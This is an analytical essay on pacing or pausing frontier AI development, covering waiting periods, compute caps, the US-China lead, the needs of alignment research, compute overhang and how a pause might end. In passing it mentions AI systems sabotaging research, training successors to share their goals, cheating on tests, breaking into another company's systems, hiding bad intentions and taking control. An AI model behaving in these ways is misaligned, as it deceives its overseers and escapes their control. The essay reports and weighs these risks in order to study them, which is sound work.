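A waiting period restricts which models a company may use for research, however much compute it has. The company can keep using older models, so research continues at the speed those models allow. If a company produces a better model every six months, a two-month wait still leaves each new model four months to help develop its successor. If better models arrive every month, the same wait means the newest model never helps, because newer ones replace it before the wait ends. A waiting period therefore restrains recursive self-improvement most when that improvement is fastest.

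Lifland and colleagues would make companies wait much longer, perhaps nine months, and Westover suggests six. Besides its effect on speed, they think waiting has the advantage of delaying the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) weigh waiting periods against compute caps. They rate caps as equally good as waiting periods or slightly better, though they say they may change their minds. Ideally they would use both, since a cap slows research immediately and a waiting period does more in the long run. They also consider a freeze, which would permanently bar models above a chosen level of capability from AI research.

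Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could make many small improvements and argue that none of them counted. A company could also manipulate the starting date, because it can keep adjusting a model after the main training run and decide for itself when training has finished.

Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts research on alignment, security and safety. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objects that the company decides which work qualifies. Outside evaluators could reduce this problem if they see enough of the company's work. Amodei calls them the key to verifying any promise to pace development, and Anthropic agreed in October to independent assessment by METR. Dean and Larsen think auditors could check waiting periods with the same compute logs they would use for a cap.

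### Delayed training runs

Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January. Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, is the first and usually the largest stage of building a language model. Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay, and that the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. According to The Straits Times, the delay allowed Anthropic to move staff to security and monitoring, and to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

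Delaying one training run is the weakest of these measures because the company's other research continues. During the delay, its researchers can test ideas on smaller models and use the best ideas in the delayed run. A government that wanted a longer slowdown would have to delay one run after another or limit the research between them.

Outsiders also struggle to verify the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and that the company alone decides when it is ready. It adds that, in its 26 October filing for a stock-market listing, Anthropic had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. The newsletter accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk.

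Anthropic has also held back the general release of some new models. According to Tech Trenches, it held back Mythos from February to June 2026. Such delays can protect the public from misuse, but a company can keep developing its next model in the meantime. For this reason, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* does not count them as pacing.

### How much time the measures would buy

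Lifland used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how much Amodei's measures would delay several milestones. The table also includes Dean and Larsen's rough estimate for a compute cap.

| Measure | What the estimate assumes | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; about 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
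| Wait of 14 days | Continues throughout the period of rapid self-improvement | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Six-week delay to pre-training | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
| Cap of 15% of compute on capabilities research | Starts in January 2027 | About a year to the "intelligence explosion", a period of extremely fast self-improvement |

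Lifland calls the assumption about small improvements generous, since Amodei's rule would cover only significantly better models. But he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pre-training delay. The figures for the longer wait are medians of wide distributions, and he considers them highly uncertain. The estimate for the cap comes from the cap's designers and measures a different event, so it does not show precisely how much better a cap would be.

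Even so, the estimates differ enough to be useful for comparing the measures. Amodei wrote in September that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland estimates that the wait Amodei wants in law would provide a few months and the one Anthropic has adopted would provide a few weeks. Only the compute cap would provide close to a year. Dean and Larsen think a year would most likely be too little to stop AI systems from taking control, and want governments to use it to arrange something more durable.

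Lifland says the short waiting period also lets Anthropic practise the technique, and extending an existing period is easier than introducing one in an emergency. Amodei says the company may increase the 14 days over time.

### How far the United States can slow down alone

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian countries, mainly China, or Chinese projects would overtake them. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimates that China is six to seven months behind. If each month of delay shortened this lead by a month, the United States would stay ahead under Amodei's longer waiting period but not under a cap that delayed it by a year.

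But a slowdown in the United States would probably slow China too. Chinese companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones, copy methods that have already worked and sometimes benefit from stolen secrets. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. It concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) makes a similar argument based on hardware. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and compute increasingly substitutes for researchers as AI systems take over more research. This advantage would shrink if export controls failed, or if China pooled its chips while American companies kept theirs separate.

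The size of the US lead over China may not determine whether slowing down is politically possible. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She writes that evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind over the past year, but Americans still describe China as catching up. Many people she spoke to wanted a larger lead first, but one way to get it is to push American AI forward, including through recursive self-improvement, which pacing is supposed to restrain.

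### AI 2040 and its fallback

An agreement with China would ease the worry about losing the lead. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in 2026, is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and most other countries join. In the scenario, the deal delays superintelligence from about 2030 to 2040.

At the start, both countries declare their AI data centres, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models, though companies can still run existing ones. After long negotiations, training resumes under what the scenario calls "Total Research Transparency". Frontier companies have to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models, but they keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. A company could no longer profit from a secret breakthrough, so it would have less reason to race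 for one. Other governments could also see dangerous research and object to it. Regulators try to make most of the remaining progress come from more compute, which is easier to control than ideas.

The plan is also meant to discourage cheating. China would put its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would put its own in Mongolia, so each country's chips would be within easy reach of the other's forces. If the deal collapsed, neither side could expect to keep the compute it had built up.

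The AI Futures Project is sympathetic to MIRI's halt but thinks that even a well-run one could fall apart within a decade or so and start another dangerous race. It would rather let capabilities grow slowly so that people can use better AI for safety research while the agreement lasts. MIRI would ban research into more efficient methods, while the AI Futures Project's Plan A would publish it. If a published method allowed someone to train dangerous AI on a small number of chips, controls on large data centres would no longer be enough. Publishing also does not always slow research. Google's researchers published the transformer, and other companies built on it.

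The ten extra years depend on governments carrying out the plan well. The scenario assumes that the United States acts in its own and the world's best interests, while China behaves as it would in reality. It is therefore much more useful for judging what such a deal might achieve than whether one will happen.

As part of a fallback called Plan B, Lifland advises resuming development slowly if China insists on racing. The United States would also try to slow China to gain more time, which Westover describes as sabotaging China. Under Plan B, the American lead would thus again limit how far the United States could slow down, and sabotage could make a later agreement harder to reach.

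### Too small or too vague

Häggström finds Amodei's steps almost worthless. In his analogy of a driver in fog who needs to stop, Amodei's offer amounts to slowing from 90 km/h to 85. He supposes that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the point where the company can no longer control its AI. A 14-day wait for each generation would add 84 days. This figure is generous, because it assumes no progress during the waits, whereas Anthropic would keep working with its older models. Lifland estimates two to four weeks, for somewhat earlier milestones.

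Häggström also objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer waiting period unless its competitors do. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay this, whatever the others do. He supports a policy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA), as do Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The blogger Scott Alexander argued against the policy in November.

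Amodei argues for continuing because a leading company can set an example. He says recruits and customers reward good safety practices, which pushes other companies to copy them. He admits that staying ahead also speeds up the field. His argument is strongest if better practices can make AI safe. Under the hard-alignment hypothesis, no company yet has a practice that would prevent the breakdown, so the leading company would have to set an example by slowing down.

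Other critics object that the word "pacing" has no settled meaning. ChinaTalk credits several people, including Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, with good work on how the United States might pace, but says that there are countless proposals and that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like. The definitions differ on when restrictions would begin. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another think tank, describes pacing as a conditional rule. Governments would set thresholds for the kinds of automated research likely to cause severe harm, and a company that crossed one would have incentives to move resources elsewhere, for example into new applications of AI. This would slow nothing until a company crossed a threshold, while Westover and Lifland want restrictions immediately.

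The vagueness makes agreement easier, which may be one reason so many people signed the July letter, but it also makes it hard to tell whether a company has paced its development enough. Pachocki's proposed limits, for example, restrict how far development can go more than how fast. The AI Futures Project's proposals are more specific, with percentages, waiting times and auditors, but Lifland and colleagues present them as tentative, the product of less than a week's work.

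## Whether extra time produces a solution to alignment

Slowing or stopping frontier development only postpones an alignment breakdown, unless the delay lasts forever or someone uses it to work out how alignment can survive growth in capabilities. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith starts from the premise that, in some realistic scenarios, AI will kill or disempower everyone unless developers hold back to give alignment research more time. Delay is necessary in those scenarios, but whether it is enough depends on what alignment researchers lack.

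### What the research needs

Alignment research needs researchers, time for steps that must be done in sequence, and AI systems that exhibit the problem. A delay provides much more of some of these than of others.

Companies and governments can put more people on alignment research without slowing AI, either by hiring them or by moving them from capabilities research. A delay helps if it frees people for this work or gives newcomers time to learn the field. One reader of MIRI's 2024 strategy update noted that students routinely spend five or six years on a bachelor's and a master's degree, and suggested trying a longer training programme for alignment researchers before giving up on them.

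Serial time is the time taken by steps that people cannot do in parallel. Researchers cannot repair a flaw in a theory before someone finds it, and an experiment often has to finish before they know what to try next. Suppose a problem requires S years of such steps, plus W years of work that the present researchers could share with newcomers. With n times as many researchers, solving the problem takes S + W/n years.

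In 2022, Soares estimated that the handful of people doing the work he favoured would need a century. If 20 of those years were serial, meaning that adding researchers could not shorten them, ten times as many researchers would need 28 years, and a hundred times as many would need almost 21. If only one year was serial, a hundred times as many researchers would need about two years. Nobody knows the real split between serial and parallel work, and these calculations optimistically assume that newcomers are as good as the existing researchers.

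Guesses about the time needed to solve alignment vary widely. *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously* raises the possibility that alignment needs 10 to 30 years of serial research. *We’re not ready*, an essay on pausing AI, argues that alignment science is too young for anyone to predict when the necessary breakthroughs will come, and that even decades might not be enough. One reader of MIRI's update thought researchers could solve the technical problem within ten years, perhaps much sooner.

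### The access dilemma

A pause may keep researchers from studying the systems they most need to study. Suppose alignment breaks down only above a certain level of capability. If developers pause below that level, researchers can study existing models for years without seeing the breakdown. They may develop promising methods, but the first real test will come after development resumes, on a system that may be too capable for anyone to correct. If developers pause above that level, researchers can see the breakdown, but only because a system whose alignment has failed already exists.

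Soares has compared building safe general AI to building a space probe, which engineers may be unable to repair after launch. Yudkowsky likewise thinks most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first attempt that matters.

The dilemma is worst if a system becomes dangerous at the moment its alignment fails, which is roughly what Soares expects. If alignment starts to fail in systems still too weak to do catastrophic harm, researchers can study the failure in relative safety, and the best time to pause is while developers are building such systems. But nobody can tell in advance how wide this range of capability is, and developers might pass through it without noticing, given the unforeseen jumps in ability that Pachocki reported.

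Researchers could get around the dilemma with a theory good enough to predict how a system's goals change as its capabilities grow, much as engineers calculate how much load a bridge can bear before anyone drives over it. They could also look for smaller failures in weaker systems, as OpenAI did in its experiments with documents about well-behaved AI. But until they have seen alignment break down in a more capable system, they cannot be sure that the smaller failures have the same causes.

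Developers could instead raise capabilities in small steps and study each new system before building the next. Small steps make it easier to catch a failure early, although any step could still go too far. The policies in the previous two sections differ greatly in how much access they allow.

| Policy | Serial time gained | Systems that researchers could study |
|---|---|---|
| Halt under MIRI's draft treaty | Possibly decades | Existing models, and new ones from approved medium-sized training runs |
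| Cap of 15% of compute on capabilities research | About a year, by its designers' estimate | New frontier models, which would arrive later |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | A few months | Each new frontier model, including during the wait |

Although waiting periods slow development only slightly, they let alignment researchers study the newest model while the company is barred from using it to improve its successor. Anthropic's rule allows this research, but its 14-day wait gives researchers little time to learn much.

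### The record before capable models

In 2023, a few months after the open letter, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made a historical case against pausing. Her premise was that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so engineers have to watch how it behaves, correct it and check the result. She argued that a pause would break this loop by confining alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4, which she thought developers could already align fairly well.

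As evidence, Belrose cites the years before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had nothing close to a general intelligence to experiment on. They wrote theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran small experiments in reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards. She considers this period an earlier "pause" and thinks the research went badly.

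MIRI, which led the theoretical work, has admitted that its research did not succeed in time. Belrose's other main example is a research programme that the computer scientist Stuart Russell began in 2016, in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences without knowing in advance what they are. She says researchers now widely see it as mostly irrelevant to modern AI.

Belrose also thinks the period may have done harm, because misleading ideas spread when researchers had no experiments to refute them. One of her examples is the comparison with human evolution, which is Soares's main evidence for the sharp left turn. She expects a new pause to have the same effect, with plausible but false theories becoming orthodoxy.

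This history is weaker evidence than it looks, because the early field lacked researchers as well as capable models. Either shortage could explain its failure, and a pause today would start with far more researchers and far better models. The evidence from after 2020 is also ambiguous. Belrose credits those years with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model toward the answers people prefer. RLHF made language models much more helpful and less harmful, so access to capable models clearly helped researchers fix faults that those models displayed. But under the hard-alignment hypothesis, the most important fault is one that no model has displayed yet.

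Belrose's optimism also depends on capabilities improving steadily. She thinks almost all the catastrophic risk from misalignment comes from sudden jumps in capability. Without jumps, developers can use each well-tested model to help align the next, slightly stronger one, and the access dilemma mostly disappears. Soares expects a jump, so he could agree with her about the value of experiments and still think the decisive one would be fatal.

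Another of Belrose's points is harder for supporters of a halt to answer. RLHF made models more useful as well as better behaved, and she concludes that alignment research may be unable to flourish while capabilities research is on hold. MIRI's treaty would run into this problem because its inspectors would have to decide which alignment experiments also make general AI more capable. They could block useful alignment work if they were strict, or let capabilities research continue as alignment work if they were lenient.

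### What existing models can teach

Amodei largely agrees with Belrose about 2023. In September, Amodei wrote that slowing down made little sense then, because models could not act coherently in the world and could do little deception or hacking. He compared trying to fix their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks this has changed completely, and calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

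This is a strong reply to the historical argument because it is consistent with the history. Researchers who paused today would have models that cheat on tests and agents that broke into another company's systems, and would have time to finish studying them. At the current pace, developers often replace a model before anyone understands it.

Interpretability is the clearest example of work that could continue without new models. In an earlier essay, Amodei compared its goal to a highly precise MRI scan that would reveal a model's inner workings. Several breakthroughs had convinced him that the field was on the right track, but he warned that AI was further ahead and advancing very quickly. A slowdown would give interpretability more time to catch up.

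In *AI #191* (2026), Mowshowitz reports a newer claim that individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, mostly have a single meaning that people can understand. If so, researchers could label a network's neurons one by one. Mowshowitz thinks the first reactions exaggerated the finding, but he still lowered his estimate of how hard the remaining work will be. Many people could share the labelling, so it would need little serial time.

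Researchers could use these tools on existing models to address the disagreement Byrnes identified, over whether a well-behaved model has a robust motive to be obedient or only something that resembles one in training. If they found only a resemblance, they would have a warning before any breakdown. A reassuring result would be less conclusive. Soares expects a system's concepts to change as it becomes more capable, so labels that fit today's networks may not fit later ones.

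Belrose is more hopeful about what developers can do with full access to a model. Gradient descent, the standard training method, slightly adjusts all of a model's internal numbers in the direction that improves its performance. She argues that this would almost certainly weaken any secret plan to harm people, because the plan would not improve the model's ratings and gradient descent tends to find simple solutions. She also points to humans, whose fairly simple inborn reward systems reliably produce empathy and parental instincts.

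Her argument is most convincing for plans that a model forms during training. Soares worries about systems that gain much of their ability afterwards, when no training process is there to correct them. Researchers could get some evidence on this from existing models too, by giving them long tasks, letting them learn as they work and checking whether their aims change.

### Time for theory

A pause takes little away from theorists, who can work without more capable models. One reader of MIRI's update argued that a field can look stuck for years and then move quickly once someone drops a wrong assumption, and compared alignment to physics in the late nineteenth century. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether, the substance they thought carried light. Even Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré, who had many of the main ideas of special relativity, never took the final step that Einstein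 did.

The same history also fits Belrose's fear. Excellent physicists worked for decades without finding the answer while they shared a mistaken idea. They could also test relativity safely once they had it, but nobody could safely build the systems needed to test the most important predictions of a theory about very capable AI.

Yudkowsky has written that he no longer expects this civilisation to solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because its institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. This is one reason he and Soares would use a halt to enhance human intelligence first. If he is right, more researchers and more years would produce more proposed solutions, but nobody would know which to trust.

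Wei Dai, who has debated alignment with MIRI's researchers for years, is less certain that the problem is so hard. But he shares the worry about recognising a solution, and has warned that the field could soon produce fake progress that most people cannot tell from real progress.

### AI systems as alignment researchers

Many researchers hope to get more out of a delay by having AI systems do much of the work. Carlsmith has drawn up a general map of the problem that shows where this would fit. He distinguishes between a developer's capability frontier, meaning the most powerful systems it has built, and its safety range, meaning the most powerful systems it could build safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the safety range, which depends on three factors:

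- **Safety progress** extends the safety range, for example through better control of a model's motives or tighter limits on what it can do.
- **Risk evaluation** locates the frontier and the edge of the safety range, and forecasts where further development will lead.
- **Capability restraint** keeps developers from going beyond the safety range. Halts and pacing are both forms of restraint.

Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered in toxic slime. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime and a weak flashlight that helps them find it. Restraint is their ability to stay where they are until the way is clear. A pause keeps them in place, but someone still has to melt the slime. The access dilemma arises because the flashlight may not reach the slime ahead.

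Unenhanced humans, enhanced humans or AI systems could do the alignment research. AI systems have an advantage because developers can copy them and run them quickly. Copying adds researcher effort, and speed could shorten the serial steps that are mostly thinking. Steps spent waiting for a long experiment would shrink much less.

Carlsmith describes automated alignment researchers, a global pause and enhanced human labour each as a possible "waystation", an intermediate goal that makes the remaining work easier. A waystation does not itself solve alignment, so anyone who proposes one has to explain what comes next. He is disturbed by how many approaches seem to imply that "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die". But he warns against preparing only for the hardest case, because people who insist on provably safe AI may neglect imperfect methods that would help if the problem is easier.

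Anthropic published some evidence for using AI labour in August 2026, in a study where automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. The result suggests that AI systems can do useful alignment research on faults in existing models. The study could not test whether the fixes would survive a large growth in capability, because the more capable systems did not exist. Mitigating a failure is also a lower standard than ruling it out, and a single uncorrected failure could cause a catastrophe in a system as powerful as the ones Soares worries about.

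In *The Curve Bends You* (2026), an account of an AI conference, Mowshowitz argues that letting AI systems take over alignment research would be close to suicidal. He thinks alignment is connected to every part of the world, which makes it one of the hardest things for an AI to get right even if it means well, and that each system would pass its mistakes on to the next. He describes AI companies' plan as fixing the everyday faults of current models and then having those models work out the rest. He says the companies are terrified that AI is moving too fast for them to finish even the first part.

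Supporters of automated research reply that humans do not have to solve the whole problem themselves. Humans need to build one AI system that is more capable than they are and faithfully pursues their interests on long, open-ended tasks that nobody can check, and then give it enough time. This is a smaller task than aligning superintelligence, but it still requires alignment that holds without supervision.

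The plan therefore depends on AI systems becoming good enough to do most alignment research well before alignment breaks down. Developers could then stop at that level and use the systems for years. If alignment breaks down first, the automated researchers will be unreliable when people need them most. Anthropic's study is mildly encouraging about how useful AI researchers already are, but it provides little information about how close a breakdown is.

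### A year or two, or many years

Amodei hopes to greatly reduce the risk with an extra year or two. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would use the time for operational excellence, alignment, interpretability, and testing and evaluation.

Better operations and testing have the most predictable benefits, because companies can usually recognise the faults they are looking for. The security fixes Anthropic made during its recent delay are a good example. Such work could prevent a repeat of the attack on Hugging Face, but it would do much less against a breakdown that no test on current models can reveal. For that danger, Amodei's case depends on the other two items, alignment and interpretability, where progress is much harder to schedule.

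Lifland and his colleagues, who want many years of slowdown, do not believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with help from AI systems. They call the companies' plans for using that help "nebulous".

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Amodei's estimate concerns a large reduction in risk, while Lifland and his colleagues want high confidence about superintelligence. Both could be right if, in a year or two, developers could fix most of the faults they can already see but not solve the harder problem. But in November Amodei wrote that the right choices can make the risks "very small", a stronger claim that Lifland directly disputes.

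Their estimates also imply different amounts of serial time. A year or two is plausible if researchers can learn most of what they need from current models, and if thousands of people and AI systems can share the work. If the solution requires a new theory, many years is the safer guess, and even that could be too short.

A slowdown can start before anyone knows which of these estimates is right. In the first year, researchers could check whether their methods for reading one model still work on a slightly stronger one, and whether fixes made by automated researchers survive further training. Good results would make Amodei's estimate more credible, and bad ones would be a reason to extend the slowdown. For this to work, governments would need to be able to extend the slowdown, and researchers would need enough access to new models to run the tests.

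## What happens when a pause ends

Even if researchers use a pause well, somebody eventually has to lift it. By then, developers may have far more computing power than when they stopped, and could build a much more capable system almost at once. Some critics of pausing instead fear that investors would leave and development would never restart.

### Compute overhang

Compute overhang is computing power that accumulates during a pause and that developers can use all at once when the pause ends.

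1. Governments cap training, so no company may use more compute on a model than the largest run before the pause.
2. Companies keep buying chips, because customers still want to use existing models. Most of these chips can also train new ones.
3. Chip designers make faster chips, and engineers connect more of them into a single cluster.
4. Governments lift the cap. The largest possible run jumps to whatever the biggest cluster can handle.

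*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) found that the performance of leading AI clusters grew about 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025. If that rate held through a five-year pause, leading clusters would be about 100 times (2.5⁵) as powerful at the end as at the start. Without the pause, developers would have reached the same scale, but they would have trained several smaller models on the way.

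The figure of 100 assumes that clusters keep growing at the old rate and that training methods do not improve. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year and better methods make it *a* times as effective each year, a pause of *t* years ends with effective compute jumping by a factor of (*g* × *a*)ᵗ.

| What happens during a five-year pause | g | a | Jump at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters grow at the old rate, methods stand still | 2.5 | 1 | About 100 times |
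| Budgets stay flat, chips get cheaper, methods stand still | 1.32 | 1 | About 4 times |
| Production of training chips stops, methods stand still | 1 | 1 | None |
| Production of training chips stops, methods improve slowly | 1 | 1.5 | About 8 times |
| Production of training chips stops, methods improve at the old rate | 1 | 3 | About 240 times |
| Clusters and methods both improve at the old rate | 2.5 | 3 | About 24,000 times |

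The 1.32 is the yearly growth factor for the computing power a dollar could buy from 2006 to 2021, when it doubled about every two and a half years. The 3 is the estimate Scher and colleagues use in their draft treaty, and the 1.5 is only an illustration.

At these rates, better methods add more than better chips. A government that stopped chip production but let research continue could still face a larger jump than the usual figure of 100. Methods would probably improve more slowly during a pause than before it, though, because researchers find some improvements only by running large experiments. A pause that covered only the largest training runs would let most other research continue, so methods would improve faster than under a ban on frontier research.

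*Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, examines whether a company that resumed larger runs would only scale up at its old rate or catch up with where it would have been without the pause. Catching up takes money, a large enough cluster and staff who know how to train at that scale. The table therefore shows only what the chips would allow, and the first runs after a pause might well be smaller.

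There is little historical evidence about what happens when a pause ends. A comment on *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* cites the treaty that limited the size of navies between the world wars. After it ended in 1936, the United States built only 10 new battleships but 141 aircraft carriers. Much of that surge was due to the Second World War, so the surge is weak evidence that caps cause rebounds. The years under the cap are a better parallel, because American designers got more performance out of ships within the weight limits, much as AI researchers could get more out of each chip.

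### Fewer systems to learn from

Suppose alignment starts to fail visibly at a certain amount of training compute, and the failure becomes catastrophic at ten times that amount. Developers who use 2.5 times as much compute for each new model will train two or three models in this range, and researchers can study the failure in each. Developers who increase compute a hundredfold in one step may train none.

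If faults appear gradually and people can correct them at every level of capability, a jump in capabilities would be a setback. Developers would find several generations' worth of new faults in one system and need longer to fix them. Under the hard-alignment hypothesis, the same jump could take developers from a system that seemed well behaved to one that nobody could correct.

The jump in capabilities would matter less if alignment broke down as abruptly as Soares expects, because researchers would have learned little from the intermediate systems it skips. It would do the most damage if warning signs would have appeared only in those systems.

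Developers could quickly train intermediate models and study each one before moving on, rather than use all their compute on the first run. But studying a model takes much longer than training it on a huge cluster, and a competitor with the same chips might not wait.

### Breakout

In nuclear arms control, breakout time is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb if it abandoned its commitments. *AI breakout time* applies the idea to an AI pause. Existing models help researchers build their successors, so the last fifth of the way to dangerous capabilities takes less time than the fifth before it. If governments set a pause at a higher capability level, a rogue developer needs less time to reach dangerous capabilities.

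Accumulated chips shorten the time further. A run that took 90 days before the pause would take less than a day on a cluster a hundred times as powerful. As the end of the pause approached, each government would know that its rivals could train this quickly, and would have a reason to start early.

Theft could also shorten a pause. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, worries that if a company built very powerful AI and delayed its release for safety reasons, somebody would steal the system or the techniques behind it. The thief could then match the company's progress without having paid for the research.

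### Ways to prevent a jump

#### Capping the number of chips

Limits on chip production address the hardware part of the overhang directly. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, argues that governments could halt production entirely if they had to. Only three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and factories for frontier chips are currently too large and complex to build in secret. *The Closing Window* (2026) finds that tracking new chips is much easier than tracking those already sold. A cap therefore works better the earlier it starts. It could fail if somebody found a way to make AI chips without today's enormous factories, though the paper considers this speculative.

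Stopping all AI chip production would prevent people from making more use of existing AI. In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" of perhaps ten years to avoid this. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* interviews two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday. Factories would switch from chips that can train frontier models to inference-only chips, which restrict the operations that training needs. Manufacturers could also design these chips to run only approved models.

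In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group add that countries would phase out the old training chips once enough inference-only chips were available. When the pause ended, developers would have to wait for factories to make training chips again, so the available compute would grow over months or years, giving governments time to react.

This design does not stop methods from improving, and the group says the possible length of the pause depends partly on gains in training efficiency. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 100,000 chips at the start of a ten-year pause would need only two at the end. If it grew 1.5 times a year, the same model would need about 1,700. At the faster rate, the hardwired pause would fail long before the ten years ended unless governments also restricted research.

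#### Resuming in steps

Governments could also raise the training cap gradually. Lifland and colleagues regard a complete pause as a stopgap. Companies might have to spend all their compute on running models for customers until governments had rules for resuming training at a controlled pace.

Gradual resumption could take years. Suppose clusters keep growing 2.5 times a year, and after a five-year pause governments raise the cap on compute per training run 2.5 times every six months. The cap would take another five years to catch up with the clusters. If governments raised it only 2.5 times a year, it would never catch up. Companies would always have about a hundred times as much compute as they could legally use for one run, which would give them a strong commercial reason to lobby for faster increases.

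Limiting chip production as well would shrink the backlog. The steps would then be easier to keep, and governments would be less tempted to abandon the schedule and use the whole backlog at once.

#### Spreading compute between countries

Placing each country's new data centres within reach of its rival's forces, as in *AI 2040: Plan A*, would also discourage breakout.

Hidden chips would remain a problem, and they would matter more under a cap on the world's chips. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips would be 1% of a legal stock of ten million but 10% of a stock of one million. Governments that set a lower cap therefore need better detection.

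### Whether development would restart

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that a pause would be very hard to reverse. It attributes AI progress to Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, and to growing investment, which depends on momentum and the mood of financial markets. If a pause broke that momentum, developers would struggle to restart, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period in which funding and interest collapse. Only Moore's law would then push AI forward. The post considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

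This prediction conflicts with the one about overhang. A large overhang builds up only if companies keep buying chips during the pause, and in a winter they would stop. In the table, the jump is only about fourfold if budgets stay flat. A critic can reasonably worry about both outcomes, but the more likely one is, the less likely the other becomes.

Bayesian Investor's *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) models a two-year pause that begins in 2028 and cuts spending on AI training by 90%. In the model, frontier AI companies immediately lose 69% of their market value and recover little of it within a year. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, falls by about 28%.

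In the model, AI revenue falls much less than share prices. It drops by 2% in 2028 and then grows by more than 30% a year until 2036, partly because cheaper compute leads customers to use existing models more. Lengthening the pause from two years to four only slightly deepens the immediate fall in the S&P 500, to about 30%.

The model cannot refute wolajacy's argument, because it assumes that investors expect development to resume in some form, which is the point in dispute. It also assumes that economic growth without a pause would reach 30% a year by 2040, and its author calls some of the assumptions "fairly arbitrary". But it shows how share prices could crash while AI companies kept enough customers to pay for a restart.

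Past AI winters came after products disappointed the people who had paid for them, but existing products would still work during a pause. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current capabilities could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped. Under a hardwired pause, factories would also continue making AI chips, so the industry would keep much of its expertise.

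The claim that only chips and investment matter is doubtful too. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion*, METR concluded that progress at Anthropic accelerated in late 2025 even though growth in training compute did not. METR guesses that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though outsiders cannot check the data. The same article cites the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that each unit of AI progress costs more research money than the last. If they are right, a restart would need even more investment, which supports wolajacy's worry.

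A two-year pause seems unlikely to cause a long AI winter by itself. A ten-year pause is harder to judge, since companies might disband the teams that know how to train frontier models.

A pause could also become permanent for political reasons. The longer it lasted, the more dangerous it would be to end, so governments might keep extending it. At the old rate of cluster growth, the jump at the end would be about 100 times after five years and about 9,500 times after ten. But according to a comment on *Misaligned incentives in pause scenarios*, people will want to end a pause once they have real reason to trust AI systems. That is plausible, because the benefits would be large, but a pause can make it harder to get evidence that AI systems can be trusted. A cap on chips would weaken the pressure to keep extending the pause, because the hardware overhang would stop growing.

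### Who decides, and on what evidence

If a pause has a fixed end date, nobody has to decide when alignment is good enough, but the date may arrive before researchers have made any progress. If the pause instead lasts until developers meet a condition, somebody has to judge whether they have met it.

The 2025 statement on superintelligence and MIRI's draft treaty both require experts to agree before a pause ends, so the timing depends on who counts as an expert. Researchers who expect gradual progress would probably vote to resume much earlier than MIRI would.

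The burden of proof matters as much as the choice of judges. If companies must prove that their next system is safe, the pause may last for decades, because nobody knows how to rule out hidden bad intentions in a very capable model. If regulators must prove that the system is dangerous, the pause may end before researchers have found the evidence.

Governments would also have reasons unrelated to alignment to end or extend a pause. *Financial costs of an AI pause* predicts that economic losses will create pressure for a weaker pause, and voters' fear of losing their jobs for a strong one. A commenter on it expects a messy compromise between several goals rather than a consensus that the pause should last until somebody solves alignment. Either the United States or China could leave MIRI's treaty, so the pause would in practice last only as long as both wanted it to.

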